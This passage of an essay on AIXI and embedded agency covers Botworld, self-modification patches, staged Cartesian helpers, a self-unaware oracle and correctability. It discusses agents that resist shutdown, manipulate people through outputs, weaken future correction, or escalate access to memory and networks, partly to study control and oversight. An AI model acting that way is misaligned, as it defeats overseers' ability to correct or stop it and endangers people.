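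AIXItl can't win, however large it is and however long it trains. Soares lets it play repeatedly to give it time to learn the rules, and he rewards it with the value of the cargo in the left cell if it ends the game in that cell. But AIXItl can only read percepts from the input register and write actions to the output register. No action changes the remaining registers, which hold AIXItl's own program rather than the layout Omega wants. Even the ideal AIXI would fail in a version of Botworld that could run it.

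Hutter's optimality theorem for AIXItl compares programs only by the actions they output. In Botworld, a program's text also affects the result, so a tiny program with the right text can beat AIXItl.

One objection is that a designer can always invent a world that punishes one particular agent. Soares replies that Omega trades with any robot that shows the right registers. A second objection is that AIXItl would win if it stood outside Botworld and wrote the robot's program. Soares agrees, but a machine people build will be inside the world.

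### What each patch rescues

One commenter blamed the robot's "router", the part that turns AIXItl's output into actions. If the router has no way to express "move right", no program can make the robot move right, however intelligent the program is. On this view, Soares wired his robot badly, and the fix is to let AIXItl's output reach its own code.

Soares had considered this. The rewired machine runs AIXItl only until it first rewrites itself, and after that it runs whatever program it wrote. Hutter's theorem assumes that the same algorithm chooses every action, so the theorem no longer applies. The new program might not even contain a model of its environment.

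Mennen expected such a machine to ruin itself almost at once, because nearly any rewrite before it understood its own registers would leave it useless. But Mennen thought any agent that started out ignorant of the game would have this problem. Soares's short program wins because Soares knew the rules. An ignorant agent could win only if self-modification were difficult enough that the agent learned how to modify itself before it did something fatal.

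Another commenter proposed a way to make such mistakes survivable:

1. Run AIXItl on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with no direct connection to the robot's motors. Give it the contents of the robot's registers as an observation.
2. Treat its output as a new program for the robot.
3. Save a copy of the current registers where the new program can't reach it.
4. Install the new program, with a final instruction to reload the copy.

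The new program has to be in a language that can't express endless loops, so that it always reaches the final instruction. From AIXItl's side, the game looks like any other. It sees one arrangement of registers, outputs another and sees what happened. It can produce the layout that Omega demands, and since Omega ignores everything after the eighth register, the backup can go there. (The wait loops need some care, because each ends only when the world clears the output register. The language would need a built-in command for waiting.)

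| Version | Can it win the $100? | Does the theory of AIXItl apply? | Can it make a lasting upgrade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the output register only | No | Yes, but only for comparing output | No |
| Output wired to its own code | Possibly, if it doesn't ruin itself first | Only until the first rewrite | In principle |
| Virtual, with a backup | Yes, once it has learned the rules | Yes, while nothing disturbs the backup | No |

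The backup refutes the claim that a machine running AIXItl can never rewrite its code. But reloading from the backup erases good rewrites as well as bad ones, so the patch suits a robot that has to disguise itself for a few steps better than one that has to improve. The patch's inventor accepted that AIXItl would still not understand that it could die, and that something in the environment might interfere with the backup.

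The patch doesn't help in another of Soares's games, a two-player variant of the thermometer game. Both players get 2 if they cooperate. After a long calculation, the robot can exploit a cooperating Omega, which gives the robot 3 and Omega 0. If Omega defects, each gets 1. Omega is wary, so it defects whenever the robot heats up. A robot that cooperates without much thought gets 2, but AIXItl heats up before every action, whatever it decides, so it gets 1. A virtual AIXItl produces the same heat, so it also gets 1.

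A reader suggested that the robot could run hot in every round and cooperate in most of them. Omega would then learn nothing from the robot's temperature, and would do better to cooperate as long as the robot exploited it less than half the time. This is a clever answer to an Omega that can adapt, but it fails against one committed to punishing heat. The reader didn't claim that AIXItl would think of it.

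### Would a new design take less time?

Each of these patches deals with a mistake someone had already noticed. In the discussion of *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger said he didn't understand the mistakes of Cartesian agents precisely enough to predict and stay ahead of them. He thought that by the time researchers knew which patches would make such an agent safe without making it useless, they might have built a naturalised agent from scratch.

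The second half of this argument now looks too hopeful. In 2015, Soares could only list the parts of a naturalised theory. Infra-Bayesian physicalism supplied many of them in 2021, but it needed a major revision in 2025 and still has no theory of learning. Demski and Garrabrant describe their work as an informal survey of obstacles.

Patches have come faster when people have worked on them. Wyeth dates the research behind his self-reflective AIXI to about a year and a half before July 2025, and in related work he and Hutter developed the version that recomputes its past choices. When Wyeth and Hutter looked for a proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, several results followed easily from existing theory. This suggests few people had tried before, so each approach's record partly reflects how much attention it received.

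The first half of Bensinger's argument has held up better. As a newcomer to the field, Wyeth believed he had "brilliantly solved" the problem by applying Solomonoff induction to actions as well as percepts. He and Hutter later proved that the resulting agent can fail to learn to predict even a copy of its last action, and Wyeth conceded that MIRI "had a point about this one". If such a simple variant can surprise experts on AIXI, a designer can't be confident that they have found every mistake that needs a patch.

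Wyeth also thinks the critics have set a very high bar for the alternative. A rigorous theory of embedded agency has to cover agents with limited computing power, so it would have to describe something like the best program for each physical machine. That would amount to a theory of how to build superintelligence, with only the question of its goals left over. He sees two main routes and has doubts about both:

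- **Assigning probabilities to unfinished calculations**, as some versions of updateless decision theory do. Wyeth expects this to require much of computational complexity theory. The best current proposals can outperform every method that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time, but they take exponential time themselves.
- **Designing algorithms with provably good properties**, which is how he sees infra-Bayesianism. He finds this more promising, but a superintelligence might have found better algorithms than the ones its designers studied, so the theory might describe only machines built to its specification.

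A less dualistic design also brings a risk that a Cartesian one avoids. Wyeth's reflective agents treat any boundary a designer builds in as only "a weak suggestion", so they could also unlearn something their designers wanted them to keep believing. Wyeth is not sure whether this openness is good.

In practice, the choice between patching and rebuilding has become less sharp. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drew on both Demski and Garrabrant's critique and reflective oracles, which began as an extension of AIXI, according to one of its authors. Wyeth's announcement, *New Paper on Reflective Oracles and Grain of Truth Problem*, presents an application to Self-AIXI as suggesting an embedded AIXI. These hybrids have shown that adapting the old model can be productive, at least for agents with unlimited computing power. In 2014, Soares had thought it backwards to study self-modification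 by adapting a model that leaves it out, when researchers could use toy models designed for the purpose.

### A limited machine as a helper

A commenter on Soares's game questioned whether an agent's inability to rewrite itself is a failure, since that depends on the designer's aim. Some nuclear reactors are deliberately built so that the reaction slows as they heat up, though the same property would be a failure in a bomb.

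The commenter Adele_L made a fuller case to Bensinger in 2014. A Cartesian agent would probably be slower to improve itself, because it has no natural way to conceive of doing so. Its blind spot might also act as a fuse. If it went looking for more computing power, it might find a large amount close at hand, start to reprogram it and destroy itself. Adele_L also suggested a way to use such an agent in stages:

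1. Ask it to design a better version of itself.
2. Switch it off, which should be easier than with an agent that knows what a switch would do to it.
3. Have people check the design and build it.
4. Repeat, and at some stage ask for a design that is no longer Cartesian.

Adele_L was unsure how plausible this was and still thought a sufficiently intelligent Cartesian agent would be highly dangerous. The fuse works only if the agent reaches its own hardware before it takes over somebody else's. The off switch has a deeper problem, because the repairs for the anvil problem would undo the advantage. If an AIXI has learned from harmless tampering that crushing its processor would ruin its actions, it can work out that cutting the power would do the same. Designers would have to choose between an agent that protects its hardware and one that lets people switch it off, unless they could teach it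 to treat damage and shutdown differently.

### An oracle with no concept of itself

Steven Byrnes proposed a more limited helper in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), an AI that only answers questions. It would learn to fill in missing pieces of data from the internet, and its model of the world would give no special status to the machine it runs on. AIXI doesn't know which object it is, but it does treat its own actions as a separate kind of thing. The oracle wouldn't even have a concept of its own actions. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news that such a project existed there, but it would not conclude that the project was itself.

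To find a cure for cancer, the oracle's operators would ask for the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years. If the scenario described scientists combining two therapies, people would try the combination. Byrnes argued that a system that doesn't know it has outputs can't plan to manipulate anyone with them, or act to preserve itself. But the oracle would read about itself once it became famous, and might then predict its own answers badly. The operators could avoid this by asking for a scenario in which the discoverers had no access to an AI oracle.

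Byrnes suggested two ways for the oracle to help build its successor. People could ask it how to design a safe agent. They could also describe the oracle to it in the third person, perhaps with a video of one of its calculations, and ask how scientists might improve a system of that type.

This is the strongest form of the third option because the oracle doesn't need to know that the machine in the description is itself. Bensinger had objected that people could not rely much on a Cartesian agent's intelligence to improve it, because the agent has no defined hypotheses about self-modification. Progress would become slower and less effective as designers reached the limits of their own understanding. This objection is serious for an agent that has to judge changes to itself from the inside, but much weaker for a machine that studies another machine, which even AIXI could do well.

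However, the oracle's answers would be predictions about people. If asked for a scenario in which scientists announce a safe agent, it might describe one in which the scientists are mistaken. Byrnes recognised that a predicted medicine might likewise turn out to be a plague if the scenario left out a vital detail. He proposed follow-up questions about side effects and how the treatment works. Those questions may be enough for a drug, which people can test on cells and animals first. But people would need a method of checking the design of a successor that reasons better than they do, and such a method is much of what the oracle was supposed to provide.

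Critics doubted that anyone could build the oracle. A system that knows it affects the world can often predict the world better, so training for accurate prediction might produce that knowledge, and nobody could tell in advance whether it had. Byrnes had offered Solomonoff induction as a clear example of a system with no concept of itself, but withdrew the example because the predictive program it selects might have one.

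Another critic argued that a system can have harmful effects without knowing it exists. The critic imagined a program whose only goal is to fill memory with zeros. It finds by chance a security flaw that gives it more memory, then a network connection, and floods the internet with traffic. Eventually it generates enough radiation to kill all life on Earth. Byrnes distinguished this kind of search, which repeats whatever happens to work, from planning with a model of the world. He thought only planning was unusually dangerous. The critic admitted that the story needed a lot of luck.

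Later in 2019, Byrnes replaced the proposal with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, which presents its ideas as brainstorming. He eventually added a note saying he was no longer excited about the direction.

### Which corners can a designer cut?

Bensinger accepted the idea behind these proposals, that designers will have to take shortcuts because nobody will build a perfect AI at the first attempt. He thought they should take only shortcuts that the system can later help to fix and that don't make it unsafe in the meantime. He doubted that Cartesianism was one of these, because an agent that doesn't care about its own survival might not care about any other temporary goal its designers gave it, unless that goal concerned patterns in its own percepts. Mennen's utility function largely answers that worry, but not Bensinger's other one, that dualist agents make mistakes he couldn't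 predict.

The system's ability to help fix a flaw later also depends on what it has changed by then. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent may keep its short-term performance but weaken the effect of future correction if it changes what it can represent, how it learns, or which edits to itself it accepts. For example, an edit might let an agent fit a far wider range of patterns. It would still do its old tasks well, but twenty corrections that would once have taught it a general rule might now teach it only twenty exceptions. A designer who leaves a flaw for later therefore needs to protect the agent's ability to learn from correction, even if the agent is naturalised.

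### The project that arrived first

In 2014, Bensinger worried more that Cartesian agents would never work than that they would be hostile. He feared that the people best suited to building a transparent AI with stable goals would spend years on them, while some project that relied on "sloppy, quick-and-dirty search processes" would succeed first, with disastrous results. He was right about which approach would succeed first, though the disaster he feared has not happened. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, which companies train to predict text and then train further by rewarding successful behaviour. No designer wrote down their hypothesis class or gave them a bridge rule. But his explanation was wrong, or at least incomplete, because the researchers who shared his concerns mostly worked on naturalised theories instead of AIXI, and they didn't finish in time either.

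The success of these systems shows that people can build very capable agents without settling the dispute. A trained network doesn't have AIXI's fixed boundary in its hypotheses, so its success doesn't show that a Cartesian boundary is harmless. It was trained on a great deal of writing about computers, including AI systems, and can explain what would happen if somebody cut the power to its servers. But nobody has proved that it uses this information correctly when it makes decisions about itself, so its success doesn't vindicate naturalised design either.

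Agents built on such models already rewrite their own software, and like Eurisko they do so without a theory of which properties will survive. The system in *Hyperagents* (2026) can also edit its own procedure for self-modification, but it still evaluates the results by testing them. Research on AIXI also continues. Wyeth's list of posts for 2026 includes the July announcement of a venture called AIXI Labs.
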